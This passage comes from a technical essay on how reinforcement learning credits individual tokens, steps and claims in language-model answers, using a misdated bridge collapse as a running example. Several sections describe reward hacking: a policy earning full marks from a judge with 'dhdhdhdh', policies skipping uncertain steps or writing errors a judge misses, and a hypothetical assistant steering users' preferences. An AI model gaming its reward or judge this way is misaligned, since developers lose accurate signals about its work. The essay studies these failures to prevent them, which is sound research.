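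A single unsupported claim disqualifies an answer, so longer answers fail more often even if each claim is as reliable as before. If every claim has the same independent chance of being supported, that chance must be about 91 percent for 21.4 percent of 16-claim answers to pass. At the same reliability, only 3 percent of 36-claim answers would pass. The actual share was three times that, so the extra claims would more than account for the fall in the pass rate.

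On this assumption, individual claims became slightly more reliable, while the average number of unsupported claims per answer rose from about 1.5 to 2.3. These figures are rough, because real claims aren't independent and some questions are much harder than others. But Wang and colleagues also observed that support for claims changed much less during training than checklist coverage or the share of fully supported answers.

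In a loose sense, these errors hitchhiked on the extra detail, as errors did when training favored detailed bridge answers. But withholding credit from the errors wouldn't reverse the increase, because the model would still write 36 claims and get some of them wrong.

### Evidence from released models

The AI company Anthropic publishes reports called system cards with its Claude models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to outside sources, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

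Two other models show a similar mixture. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated factual claims slightly more, and that it answered confidently in a surprising number of cases where it was unsure. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall but only 15th on a measure of how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining or admitting ignorance.

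A greater willingness to answer would explain much of this, and rewarding guesses is one way to produce it. But successive releases can differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show which part of training was responsible. The changes also don't all go in the same direction. Anthropic reports that hallucination improved markedly from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

### How to isolate hitchhiking

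None of these studies isolates the effect of hitchhiking on false claims. Soubki and colleagues isolated hitchhiking in their table of probabilities, but for an artificial trait.

A direct test would train two copies of the same model with the same prompts and rewards, giving every token its response's advantage in one copy and setting the advantage to zero for incidental claims in the other. Researchers could identify those claims with the counterfactual test. Guessing, forgetting and longer answers should affect both copies about equally, so a difference in the share of claims that are false would point to the shared credit as the cause.

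The zero would have to apply to true incidental claims as well as false ones. If 1940 appears mostly in weaker answers, penalizing those answers makes 1940 less likely and therefore 1942 more likely, even if 1942 never receives any credit.

Researchers would also need to run each version several times, because chance alone can change a model a lot, as the training with random rewards showed. The average difference between the versions would measure hitchhiking. Any extra spread among the runs with shared credit would measure how much drift shared credit adds.

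## What changes when each token is credited by its contribution to the score?

Setting the advantage of incidental claims to zero would stop them from receiving credit for other content, but someone has to find those claims first. Several training methods try to do this automatically through credit by contribution, which divides the score a response has received among its parts according to how much each part seems to have changed the score. The division doesn't involve checking whether any part is true.

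### Scoring the answer as it grows

A reward model normally outputs one number, at the last token of a response, but the same network can output a number at every earlier token too. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use these running scores to credit each token:

credit of token t = score of the text up to token t − score of the text up to token t − 1

Here is the bridge answer with invented scores. Phrases stand in for tokens to keep the table short.

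| Text added | Score so far | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| (the question alone) | 2 | |
| "A cable band slipped," | 3 | +1 |
| "the deck began to twist," | 5 | +2 |
| "and the twisting reinforced itself" | 7 | +2 |
| "until the bridge fell" | 7 | 0 |
| "in 1942." | 7 | 0 |

The credits add up to 5, the final score of 7 minus the 2 points for the question alone. The scores in between cancel out, so they don't affect the total. GRPO would give the year the same advantage as the explanation, whereas RED gives it no credit.

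RED then passes these credits to an ordinary training algorithm such as PPO. As in the earlier PPO example, credit for an explanation can still flow back to a false year that comes before it, so RED helps less when the false claim comes early.

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" The reward model gives a score of 0.8 to an answer beginning "Yes", and RED gives "Yes" the largest credit because it affects the score most. The animator Ub Iwerks created the character with Disney, so "Yes" is at best half right, but this doesn't affect its credit.

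In the main experiment, researchers trained three models to answer questions and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those the same model gave before reinforcement learning.

| Model | PPO: won / lost | PPO with RED: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% |

RED won more often with all three models. With the two newer ones, it also lost more often, and the gap between wins and losses hardly changed. On summaries of Reddit posts, the gap grew for LLaMA and Qwen2.5 and shrank slightly for LLaMA3. The reward model's scores rose in all six comparisons. These experiments measured preference, so they don't show whether RED made false claims rarer.

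### Does a score for half an answer mean anything?

The reward model learned from comparisons between finished responses, so its training did not determine its scores for unfinished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such a model may give unfinished text any score. For example, it could output zero until the last token and the full score there. RED would then give all the credit to the last token, as ordinary RLHF does.

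The theorem is about what training permits, and real reward models may behave better than that. RED's large gain with LLaMA-7B suggests that the running scores carried some information. But Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, found that dividing an ordinary reward model's score among sentences apparently made the trained policy worse. A policy trained on their own sentence-level reward model won 58.5 percent of comparisons against a policy trained on undivided scores, and 76.5 percent against one trained on the divided scores. They attribute the harm to the ordinary reward model's errors on incomplete responses.

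Their own reward model learns from the same kind of preference pairs, but it combines sentence scores into a score for the whole response. Each sentence's score is the change in the running score across that sentence, and the model learns how much weight to give each one. With equal weights, the running scores would cancel, leaving an ordinary reward model. On the benchmark RewardBench, the model picked the better of two responses 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the ordinary model. The benefit for the trained policy is less clear, because adjusting for length lowered its win rate from 58.5 to 51.4 percent.

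Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model directly on unfinished text. They cut both responses in a preference pair at the same point and treat the beginning of the preferred response as the better one. With enough data, the score reflects how likely a response with that beginning is to be preferred.

That makes the running scores interpretable, but they may still not measure each token's contribution. Suppose detailed answers win more often and also misdate the bridge's collapse more often. Answers that open with "The bridge, which fell in 1942," will then win more often than those that open with 1940, so the false year will get a higher score even though no labeler cared about it. Zhang treats such scores as predictions, which shouldn't be taken as measures of causal contribution until someone has checked them against edits or actual continuations.

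*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring unfinished text by its best possible completion instead. If the final score ignores dates, the openings with 1940 and 1942 have equally good best completions, so the year gets no credit wherever it appears. But adding a token can only rule completions out, so the best achievable score never rises as the text grows. A good explanation would therefore earn zero credit, and "high winds" would earn a penalty. Both proposals come from work on steering a model's word choices as it writes, without retraining it, so neither has been tried here as a way to assign credit.

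### Sampling the rest of the answer

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) splits a response into reasoning steps and estimates the value of the text up to the end of each step without relying on a predicted score. The current model writes several fresh continuations from that point, and their average reward is the value of the text so far. A step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that credit.

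If 3 of 8 continuations sampled before a step reach the right answer, and 7 of 8 sampled after it do, the step gets +0.5. A wrong turn that cuts the successes from 6 to 2 gets −0.5, even if the original solution still ended correctly. VinePPO can therefore discourage the kind of wrong turn Karpathy complained about, as long as the turn makes success less likely.

The method also handles the early year better than RED. If continuations from before and after "which fell in 1942" both average 6 points, the year gets zero credit, and the later explanation keeps its own credit. The year gets credit or blame only if it changes what the model goes on to write.

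Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on grade-school and competition mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. VinePPO passed the best accuracy of PPO, GRPO and other methods in as little as a third of the time, although each update usually took longer. At the same training accuracy, it also scored higher than the other methods on new problems. PPO's value network was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps.

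They also found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success. If that is typical, most of the steps that equal credit reinforces in a successful solution contributed little to its success.

Some accidental credit remains because credit is estimated from sampled continuations. Suppose half of all continuations succeed and a false statement makes no difference to this. With eight continuations from just before the statement and eight from just after it, chance alone will typically give the statement a credit of about 0.25, positive or negative. That is half the size of the 0.5 or −0.5 it would get under equal credit, before any division by the standard deviation. Reducing the typical chance credit to 0.05 would take 200 continuations at each point.

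### Dividing by sentence or segment

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that tokens are too small a unit for assigning credit. People judge responses by their claims and sentences, so spreading an overall judgment across individual tokens can magnify the reward model's noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then splits each sentence's share among its tokens.

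The method measures a sentence's influence by replacing the sentence with several variants and recording how the score changes, much like the edits that test whether the false year earned the reward. A bargaining formula turns these influences into shares of the total score. A small network, trained along with the policy, then splits each share among the sentence's tokens.

The formula makes every share positive, even the share of an error that the reward model penalizes. In the simplest case, where the sentences' influences are unrelated, the shares are roughly proportional to the size of each influence, regardless of its direction. (This is a derivation, not a result Chen and colleagues report.) Suppose an answer scores 7, and its explanation added 4 points while a separate sentence with the wrong year subtracted 1. The explanation would get 5.6 points of credit and the sentence with the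 wrong year would get 1.4. A sentence with no influence would get almost nothing, so training would reinforce a penalized error more strongly than an error that did not affect the score.

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, their method won 53 percent of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, lost 36.5 percent and tied 10.5 percent. A version that divided credit only among tokens was more likely to become unstable early in training under aggressive settings.

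RED seems to tolerate noise better than this suggests. When Li and colleagues added random noise to its token credits, about as large as the normal variation between them, and kept the total fixed, RED still beat PPO with a single reward. But random noise can average out over many responses, while a reward model may misjudge the same phrase every time.

Sentence-level credit alone would reward the false year in "The twisting reinforced itself until the bridge fell in 1942" along with the mechanism, because both are in the same sentence.

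*Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) places segment boundaries wherever token-level rewards change sharply, so a segment can be shorter or longer than a sentence. The method trains only on segments whose reward has the same sign as the whole response's reward, so it skips low-scoring phrases in good responses and high-scoring phrases in bad ones. If the reward model gave the wrong year in a good bridge answer a low reward, training would skip the year without penalizing it. Otherwise, the year would probably stay in the same segment as the surrounding text and be reinforced.

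The method improved win rates by about 10 percentage points over the same training without it, and scores on standard benchmarks by 1.3 percent on average. Li and colleagues suspect that small inaccuracies in preferred responses can increase hallucinations, but these results don't isolate that effect.

### Replaying a response with the verifier's information

Some tasks have several rewards, each from a separate verifier. When a model writes a database query, one program can check the format, another whether the query runs, and a third whether it returns the right result. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces MRTPO, a method that looks for the tokens relevant to each reward.

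It uses the information behind each verifier's decision, such as the required format, an error message or a reference query. The model processes its finished response twice, once after a prompt that includes the information from all the verifiers, and once with a single verifier's information left out. At each position, MRTPO compares the model's probabilities for the next token. A large difference marks the position as relevant to that verifier's reward, and the token's weight is

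weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (difference at this token / average difference in the response)

MRTPO multiplies the reward's advantage by this weight, then adds the results for all the rewards. In one example, a query runs properly but uses "at least 30" where the question called for "more than 30". The credit for good format goes mainly to the formatting tags, and the penalty for the wrong result falls mostly on the faulty comparison.

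Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GDPO, a method related to GRPO. GDPO computes the same advantage for each reward as MRTPO does, but spreads it evenly over the response.

| Task and model | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Unfamiliar instructions (IFBench), Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 38.8 |
| Unfamiliar instructions (IFBench), Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 38.9 |

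The figures are percentages of correct results. In a third task, calling software tools, the final scores were close, but models trained with MRTPO learned the required format much faster. After ten updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the format in 97 percent of test cases with MRTPO and 2 percent with GDPO.

The gains depended on assigning the weights to the right tokens. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the 7B model's accuracy on database queries fell to 71.0 percent, slightly below GDPO's. Replaying responses made each training step take 10 to 20 percent longer.

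Because of the 0.5 at the start of the formula, a token with no relevance to any reward still keeps half of each advantage. MRTPO would therefore only halve the accidental credit for an incidental false claim such as "1942". It could direct a penalty at the wrong year only if one of the verifiers checked the year against the correct one.

### If the score is wrong about the date

Suppose a method divided the score perfectly. The credit for the false year would then depend only on how the year affected the score.

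| Effect of "1942" on the score | Credit for the year | Direct effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Leaves it as common as before |
| Lowers it by a point | −1 | Makes it rarer |
| Raises it by a point | +1 | Makes it more common |

When the year has no effect on the score, dividing credit accurately stops the random walk that equal credit causes, but it doesn't correct existing errors. If a model gives the false date 1942 in 10 percent of its answers, training doesn't directly lower that rate. The rate can even rise indirectly, because training still favors detailed answers, which contained more false dates in the earlier example.

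When the score favors a false claim, crediting each token accurately reinforces that claim more reliably. Suppose half of the answers give the false date 1942 and half give 1940, that 1942 adds one point to the score, and that the quality of the explanation varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. If every token gets equal credit, the explanation mostly determines an answer's advantage, and about 40 percent of answers push the model away from 1942. If credit is divided perfectly, the year gets half a point more than average when it is 1942 and half a point less when it is 1940, so every answer pushes the model toward 1942. The average push is the same in both cases, but equal credit adds noise, which would slow the learning of a true date just as much.

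The result also depends on what the year is compared with, since different comparisons define different kinds of credit, as Zhang points out. If labelers reward any exact year, RED might credit "1942" because the score was lower before a year appeared. VinePPO would give it no credit if the model always writes some exact year at that place and what follows is equally good.

### Why the best policy stays the same

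Li and colleagues argue that splitting a reward according to running scores, even arbitrary ones, doesn't train the model toward the wrong goal, because RED changes a response's total reward only by subtracting the score of the question alone. That amount is the same for every answer to the question, so the answers keep their order and the best policy doesn't change.

Their proof also shows that, with an exact value function, each token has the same advantage under RED as under ordinary PPO, so the two methods would make the same updates. RED can help only because value functions are inexact in practice. Its running scores are a first guess at the values that PPO would otherwise learn from scratch, which could be useful if value networks are as poor as Kazemnejad and colleagues found.

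Bad running scores can still harm training. The score of the text before a sentence doesn't depend on what the sentence says, so subtracting it, like subtracting a baseline, leaves the average update unchanged, but erratic scores add noise. This noise may be what Qiu and colleagues ran into when they divided an ordinary reward model's score. The proof also doesn't cover methods that multiply advantages by weights or leave segments out of the update, as MRTPO and the segment method do.

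Nor does keeping the same best policy make that policy truthful. When training includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the best policy has a known form, and for two answers that differ only in the year it gives

odds of 1942 against 1940 = odds in the reference model × exp(score difference / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is seven times as likely to write 1940 as 1942. If both years earn the same score, the best policy keeps those odds. If 1942 earns one point more and β is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the false year becomes slightly more likely than the true one. RED has the same best policy as ordinary training in both cases.

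## What changes when each reasoning step is rewarded for being correct?

Rewarding each part of a response for being true or valid can penalize a false claim that has no effect on the score, which rewarding each part for its contribution to the score does not do. Most research on this approach is about mathematics, where the parts are reasoning steps and a program can check the final answer.

### Right answers from wrong steps

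Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example of a right answer with a faulty step. Their model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses six masks a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and answered 12. With an outcome reward, this solution gets the same reward as a flawless one.

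The nonsense about days is like the wrong year in the bridge answer, because the multiplication was right despite it. Other flaws help a model earn the reward. For example, a model that can't derive an answer may guess one and check that it fits. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that final-answer rewards favor this habit, because guessing and checking earns more than giving up and as much as a proper derivation. In Sober's terms, that would be selection for guessing.

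In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a solution a flawed positive if it has the right answer but at least one invalid step. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge, they found flaws in 20 to 40 percent of the correct solutions from three models. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share stayed around 30 percent.

Rewarding sound and flawed solutions equally could keep the flawed share steady, because on any one question the update doesn't directly favor sound solutions. But Ding and colleagues had reason to expect the share to fall, since flaws were rarer on questions that a model usually answered correctly. Perhaps the model kept adding flawed solutions to harder questions as it improved on easier ones. Because the flawed share held steady while the number of solutions with correct answers grew, training rewarded more flawed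 solutions over time.

### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For outcome feedback, their 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those with the right answer. For process feedback, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers also trained reward models to choose among a model's solutions. Human annotators then checked every step in 200 solutions from each system, all of which had correct answers.

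| Training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own correct solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then own correct solutions | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

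The model that imitated its own correct solutions got almost as many answers right as the one that imitated people, but it made many more errors along the way. Outcome feedback seems to have left bad steps in place more than it spread them. When the researchers added it to a model that had already learned from human solutions, step errors rose only from 11.4 to 12.1 percent, which was not statistically significant. These figures are rough. The first model's 19.8 percent error rate would be 7.9 percent if both annotators had to object to a solution, and 31.7 percent if one objection were enough.

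The outcome reward model avoided bad steps surprisingly well, though it had learned only from whether final answers were right. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85 percent of the time and the outcome labels 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. Learning from outcomes can work this way in mathematics because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. The result gives no reason to expect an outcome reward model to lower its score for a wrong year, especially one that tends to accompany good explanations.

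In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to harder competition problems and collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They used the resulting process reward model to choose among many solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78 percent of a representative set of test problems, significantly more than a reward model trained on outcomes. Because this experiment tested the reward model by having it select solutions, it didn't show what would happen if a policy were trained against the step scores.

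These scores are now out of date. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a model a tenth the size of DeepMind's with an outcome reward alone. It answered 92 percent of GSM8K problems correctly in a single attempt, while Uesato and colleagues' best system answered 87 percent correctly with 96 attempts. Outcome rewards have therefore been enough to produce right answers to such problems. Since Uesato and colleagues' work, researchers have looked for cheaper step labels and for ways to use step scores in training without letting the policy exploit them.

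### How step scores become updates

A process reward model takes a problem and a partial solution and outputs q, an estimated probability that the latest step is correct. During training, the loss for a step is −log q if people labeled the step correct and −log(1 − q) if they labeled it incorrect. An estimate of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.11 for a step labeled correct and 2.30 for one labeled incorrect.

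The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives log q as one possible reward for each step, where q is the probability that the step is correct. A step with a 99 percent chance of being correct receives −0.01, and one with a 10 percent chance receives −2.30. No step can receive a positive reward, so a policy can raise its total by writing fewer steps. If the reward were q, a policy could raise its total by adding trivial but correct steps.

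A training algorithm must then set how much credit each step gets for the steps that follow. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) add each step's score to the scores of all later steps. They convert these totals into advantages much as GRPO converts rewards, and give each step's advantage to every token in that step.

Suppose the question is how long a car takes to cross an 800-meter bridge at 20 meters per second, and the model answers in three steps. The scores are invented.

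| Step | Score | Score plus later scores |
|---|---|---|
| "Like the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which fell in 1942, this is a suspension bridge." | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| "Time is distance divided by speed." | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| "800 / 20 = 40 seconds." | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The false remark has the highest total, even though the reward model gave it a low score, because its total includes the rewards for later steps. But if the remark had given the year as 1940 instead of 1942 and scored 0.9, its total would have been 2.7, which is 0.8 higher. By the earlier formula for the average push, this difference makes 1942 less likely over many rollouts.

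One of Uesato and colleagues' arguments for process feedback concerns a hypothetical assistant trained on its users' total satisfaction, which could learn to steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own, and the rating affects only that action, the assistant gains nothing from steering them. Adding later steps' scores to the rewards for earlier steps would bring back some of that incentive.

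### Valid steps and steps that lead to a right answer

Human step labels are expensive, particularly for advanced mathematics. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with an automatic test. A language model writes eight continuations from the end of each step, and the step counts as good if at least one of them reaches the right answer. They also describe a softer version that scores the step by the fraction that do. Both versions measure a step's potential to lead to a correct answer rather than its validity.

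In the car example, all eight continuations after the remark about 1942 will probably still divide 800 by 20 and reach 40 seconds, so the Math-Shepherd test would give the false remark the same "good" label as a valid step. VinePPO also samples continuations, but it would give the remark no credit because the remark doesn't change the chance of success.

Errors that matter can pass too. If the model writes that 800 / 20 is 45, and each continuation has a 20 percent chance of correcting this, the step has an 83 percent chance of passing, because only one of the eight continuations has to succeed. On a problem so hard that only 5 percent of continuations succeed, a valid step will be labeled bad about two times in three.

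The labels were still useful for training. When the team used them to reward Mistral-7B step by step with PPO, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, while PPO with an outcome reward model reached 81.8 percent. On a harder set of problems, accuracy rose from 28.6 to 33.0 percent with step-by-step rewards and to 31.3 percent with the outcome reward model. These figures measure final answers, so they don't show whether the steps became more truthful.

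*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on labels from continuations, a judge model and people. At choosing the best of eight solutions, the one trained on continuation labels did best on average and the one trained on human labels did worst. The ranking reversed for locating errors, even though the human-labeled dataset was the smallest and the continuation-labeled dataset was the largest. A reward model that is good at finding right answers can therefore be a poor choice for penalizing false steps.

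In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) criticize continuation labels for scoring what happens after a step instead of the step itself. Their alternative also learns only from final answers, but assumes that a solution is correct exactly when all its steps are. The reward model estimates the probability that an error has occurred by the end of each step. Training averages these estimates, giving more weight to the highest ones, and compares the result with whether the final answer was wrong.

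This method located errors better than earlier ones trained without step labels. But it assumes that a solution with the correct answer has no errors, which is false for every flawed positive. A solution that reaches 40 seconds is labeled error-free, including its remark about 1942, so the reward model is trained to accept such remarks. An automatic label can't identify an error that never affects the answer without some source of information about the steps themselves.

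### Penalizing flawed solutions

Ding and colleagues get that information from a judge model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read a solution that reaches the correct answer, decide whether it contains an error, and locate the first one. The judge lost reward in proportion to how far its chosen step was from the real error, which discouraged it from merely guessing that a solution was flawed. On their benchmark, it caught 91.4 percent of flawed solutions, and 87.5 percent of the solutions it flagged were flawed.

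Their method, FAPO, gives a reward of 1 for a sound solution with the right answer, 0 for a flawed one with the right answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages as usual. The effect on a flawed solution depends on the other solutions in its group, as two invented groups of eight show.

| Group | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
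| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

Training still encourages flawed solutions while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, but discourages them once sound solutions are more common than wrong answers. Ding and colleagues wanted this change because flawed solutions seemed to help the model early in training, when it could rarely produce anything better, and to hold it back later.

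FAPO still uses a sequence-level reward. The judge finds the faulty step, but the penalty applies to every token in the solution, so the valid steps lose credit along with the invalid one. However, an error can now lower the reward even if it doesn't affect the answer.

The table compares a 32-billion-parameter model trained with FAPO to one trained on the outcome reward alone. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

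| Test | Accuracy: outcome only | Accuracy: FAPO | Flawed share of correct answers: outcome only | Flawed share: FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Flawed reasoning became much rarer in mathematics but hardly changed on the multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. Qwen3-32B both measured the flaws and labeled the judge's training data, so the policy may have learned partly to avoid errors and partly to write errors that Qwen3-32B misses. Human checkers found flawed reasoning in 15 of 60 correct answers without FAPO and 9 of 60 with it. This is also a decrease, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

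In a smaller model, the default penalty raised performance from 32.1 to 36.8, and a harsher one that began penalizing flawed solutions earlier raised it to 39.6. The judge added less than 20 percent to training time.

### Can the policy fool the judge?

In the interview with Patel, Karpathy gave a reason why step rewards hadn't replaced outcome rewards. Comparing a final answer with the known solution is simple, but giving partial credit automatically usually means using a language model as the judge. A judge with billions of parameters has weaknesses, and a policy trained against it will almost certainly learn to exploit them. Karpathy thought such training might work for 10 or 20 updates, but not for 100 or 1,000.

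In Karpathy's example, a policy's reward suddenly jumped to the maximum, as if it had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had never seen such text in training and happened to give it full marks. Patel asked whether developers could train more robust judges. Karpathy replied that they could add the nonsense to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge would have other weaknesses. He thought repeating this might make the weaknesses harder to find, but he wasn't sure.

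A policy can exploit a step-level reward without writing nonsense. Before settling on FAPO's reward, Ding and colleagues tried one based on the proportion of correct steps before the first error. The policy learned to write only steps it was very confident in and to skip the uncertain ones, which left gaps in the reasoning. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled. This could have happened even if the judge assessed every step correctly, because the weakness was in the formula that turned its assessments into a reward.

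Agrawal and colleagues measured the problem more directly by training Qwen models on competition mathematics, using a process reward model in different ways. The averages below are over six tests.

| Reward | GSM8K, 1.5B model | Average, 1.5B model | Average, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 71.1% | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 31.2% | 10.0% | 40.9% |
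| Step scores credited to their own and earlier steps | 67.7% | 21.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 27.8% | 43.6% |

When the step scores replaced the answer check, the smaller model's accuracy collapsed. On a set of hard problems, the process reward model's scores rose quickly during this training, while the number of right answers hardly changed. Crediting steps separately did much less damage but still did worse than the answer check alone. The larger model lost only about one point on average, so the collapse doesn't always happen.

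VeriGate uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, a case in which the model would learn nothing from ordinary GRPO. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the process reward model. Groups with no right answers were common, since before training the smaller model failed every attempt on 46 percent of the training problems. The average gains over an outcome reward were 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Much of the smaller model's gain came from one test, on which its score rose from 15.1 to 27.7 percent.

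These results are among the best from 2026 for step rewards in training, but they don't help much with flawed positives, which are right answers that contain false steps. In a group with both right and wrong answers, VeriGate gives each right answer full positive credit, including for any false steps. FAPO covers the opposite case, since it applies its judge only to right answers.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if a trick raises all the totals in a group by the same amount, which rules out one kind of exploitation. But a new trick would probably appear in only one or two rollouts at first. Those rollouts would have higher totals than the others, so training would reinforce the trick.

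To check for such tricks, they scored the trained models' solutions with a second process reward model that was not used in training.

| Training reward | Score from the training judge | Score from the other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The first policy had learned to write solutions that one judge scored highly. VeriGate's solutions scored lower than the first policy's with that judge and higher with the other, although both policies got under 2 percent of the final answers right in this test. Comparing scores from two judges is an easy way to detect exploitation, as long as the judges don't share the same weaknesses.

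FAPO offers the best response to Karpathy's limit of 10 or 20 updates, because it trained against a judge model for at least 200 updates without the late drop in performance seen in its outcome-only baseline. Its judge can only reduce the reward for a solution whose answer matches the known one, so "dhdhdhdh" would earn nothing without a correct answer. A policy could still learn to make errors that the judge misses. The protection also requires a known answer, and a request to explain why a bridge fell doesn't come with one.

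Another response is to avoid judge models. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes that a program check each step against rules for the operation it performs, such as what type of input it takes and what type of result it returns. A policy can't pass such a check through persuasive wording. But the check covers only what the rules specify, so a program that requires only a year will accept "1942" even if the correct year is "1940". Zhang found that 32 of the 42 credit-assignment methods he examined in detail were designed for intermediate steps that are hard to verify, so this gap is common.

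### Grading what follows an error

Suppose the model wrongly calculates that the car takes 45 seconds to cross the bridge, then doubles this to get 90 seconds for a return trip. The doubling is valid, but 90 seconds is wrong. Jia and colleagues argue that because the steps after an error build on it, whether each of them is correct by itself is no longer well defined. They therefore label the solution up to each point, and count it as wrong from the first error onward.

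Uesato and colleagues used a similar rule for their human labels. Annotators marked the first major mistake, and that step and every later one counted as incorrect. A step was a major mistake if its information was incorrect or if the solution couldn't succeed without undoing it. Under this rule, the remark about 1942 would be the first major mistake in the car example, and the two steps after it would also count as incorrect even though they contain no errors. A policy trained on such labels could lose credit for correct arithmetic because of an earlier wrong date.

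The rule also gives a model no credit for correcting itself, because the correction comes after the error. Reasoning models often try an approach, find that it fails and start again. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses instructions that let the grader count a step as good if it corrects an earlier mistake, but the grader then has to work out which later steps still depend on that mistake.

Developers may not want to reward models too generously for recovering from mistakes. Ding and colleagues suggest that a right answer reached only after a lot of backtracking is a kind of flawed positive once the model can solve the problem directly. Solutions became shorter during training with FAPO, which they attribute to the model relying less on self-correction.

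The difficulty is greatest in mathematics, where most steps build on earlier ones. The claims in the bridge answer depend on one another much less. Its explanation, that the cable band slipped and the deck twisted, doesn't depend on the year it gives, so a grader can mark the year wrong and still judge the explanation fairly.

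## What changes when each factual claim is rewarded or penalised on its own?

The claims in the bridge answer hardly depend on one another, so a verifier can check them one at a time. Several methods do this during training, usually in four steps:

1. A language model splits the response into claims, such as "the deck twisted" and "the bridge fell in 1942".
2. A verifier compares each claim with evidence, which is usually a set of documents supplied with the question.
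3. A program finds the tokens that express each claim.
4. The training algorithm changes the advantages of those tokens to match the verdicts.

The third step takes care because a verifier can only check a claim that makes sense by itself. If the answer says "It fell in 1942", the language model rewrites this as "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in 1942", and the program must trace the rewritten claim back to the original words. Xie and colleagues traced back about 98.3 percent of the facts they extracted during training.

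### Errors marked by people

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer questions from supplied passages. Human annotators marked the parts of each answer that were irrelevant or repetitive, and the parts that were wrong or that the passages didn't confirm. They also noted missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three kinds of error. The factual reward model gave every sentence a positive or negative reward, which PPO training applied at the sentence's last token.

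The annotators took about six minutes per question to mark errors, the same as to compare whole answers, and they agreed with one another more often when marking errors. A reward model trained on whole-answer comparisons correctly predicted people's choices only 57.2 percent of the time.

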